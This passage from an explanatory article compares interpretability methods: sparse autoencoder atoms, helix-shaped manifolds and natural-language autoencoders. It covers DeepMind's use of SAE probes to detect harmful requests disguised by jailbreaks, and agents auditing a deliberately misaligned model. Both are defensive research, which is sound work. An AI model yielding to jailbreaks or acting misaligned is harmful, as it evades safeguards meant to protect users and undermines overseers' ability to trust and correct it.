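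The saving also depends on finding a simple set of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on atoms for the more semantic steps, such as planning the next word. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that aren't known continuous variables. They mention hierarchies and large-scale structure in a network's weights as other possible ways to make a computation easier to understand. They haven't measured how much effort that understanding takes. Fel and colleagues' bit counts come closest, but they measure how much information is needed to transmit activations.

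Gurnee and colleagues combined several descriptions. They used atoms to orient themselves, a six-dimensional subspace to change the count, the curve to explain how the model builds and uses the representation, and 150 probes, one for each count, to analyse attention heads.

### The year 1989 in both descriptions

Years show what each description makes easy. Bhalla and colleagues report both a helix and atoms related to decades and last digits in Llama 3.1 8B. In a simplified version, ten atoms stand for the decades of the twentieth century and ten for the last digits, and each is either on or off. The year 1989 is then "1980s" plus "ends in 9". If the helix makes one turn per decade, 1989 is 89 steps above 1900 and 324 degrees round.

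| Question | Twenty atoms | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| Is the year in the 1980s? | Check one atom. | Check whether the height is between 80 and 89. |
| What is the next year? | Switch off both atoms and switch on "1990s" and "ends in 0". | Move up one step and round by 36 degrees. |
| Is 1989 closer to 1980 or 1990? | 1980, because both years use the "1980s" atom. | 1990, which is the next point on the curve. |
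| Does the text mention the Berlin Wall? | Check another atom, if the dictionary has one. | The helix doesn't contain this information. |

The answers to the third question follow from the distances between years. If all twenty atoms are at right angles to each other and have a strength of 1, then 1989 is 1.41 from 1980 and 2 from 1990. On a helix with a radius of 1 that rises by 0.1 per year, 1989 is 1.09 from 1980 and 0.63 from 1990.

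This contrast is less sharp for real atoms because their strengths vary. If the atom for the 1980s were also weakly active for 1979 and 1990, neighbouring years would share atoms, and the dictionary could represent how close they are. But readers would then have to interpret several strengths together instead of a simple yes or no.

Years are also a favourable case for the helix because people already have names for both its coordinates, the date and the last digit. Someone searching for texts about the 1980s would probably still prefer the atom, but the helix might be more useful for studying how a model works out the time between two events.

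### How sparse autoencoders perform on practical tasks

The most direct way to test whether a description is useful is to use it for a task and compare it with simpler methods. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for SAEs, using them to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The test used kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE atoms to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

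The ordinary linear probe did better than the SAE probes, though the SAE probes helped the team quickly find misleading patterns in their dataset. The team removed these patterns before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned them. The team suggests two explanations for the result. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe combines many concepts, or the concept may exist and the SAE failed to learn it. In the second case, the SAE's dictionary lacks a feature that a safety researcher would need.

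In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs. SAEs at first looked promising for finding accidental correlations, detecting poor-quality datasets and training probes that use several tokens, but methods without them achieved similar results. In a post about this work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that they wanted SAEs to win, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

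The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. They based this on several negative results, including other groups' work on steering and on making models forget information, as well as on known defects such as absorption. They still saw some promise in using SAEs to audit models and generate hypotheses about text.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned what the probing experiment showed about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into understandable concepts might not make a probe that uses a few of them generalise better. He thinks a fairer test is to let people choose which atoms a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those atoms. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the atoms related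 to gender, without needing labelled data that isolated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words was later found to work well on this task too, which weakened the evidence that the method would succeed on harder ones.

Marks also doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind. He agreed with another commenter that SAEs are more like clustering algorithms than a way to find a model's true directions. On this view, a dictionary can be useful for exploration even if the strong atomic account is false. Kenny Peng and co-workers drew a related distinction in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

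These results are evidence against relying on current dictionaries, but they provide little support for manifolds, because a linear probe can succeed under either account.

Goodfire promote manifold methods mainly for control, and the experiments by Wurgaft, Appapogu, Raval and their colleagues all measured steering. None compared a manifold with a linear probe on a task such as detecting harmful requests. Shafran and colleagues' test on continents measured whether researchers had isolated the right information, not whether it helps with a practical task.

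### Explaining activations in ordinary language

Some researchers avoid choosing between atoms and manifolds by translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, which has only the first part of the model's layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction, explains that the second copy is necessary because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check the description directly.

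This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text and later penalise the writer for moving too far from its starting point. The trained systems explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, up from 30 to 40 per cent after the initial training on summaries.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model switched from "rabbit" to another word about half the time, mostly "mouse" or "house". Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model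 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. They led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a practical task, asking AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with access to the descriptions were more successful than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. An earlier version of this exercise used SAEs, but Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative there.

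Natural language solves the naming problem more directly than atoms or manifolds do, because a description can use any words and isn't limited to a fixed dictionary. It does less to meet the other requirements, because it provides no list of units to check for gaps, and a description of one activation doesn't explain how the next layer uses it. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for broad themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

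A description's claims about the input are easy to check against the text, but its claims about the computation are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study of the method, says that even an implausible account of the computation can't be ruled out, such as a description that mentions dogs when the model is reading a baking recipe.
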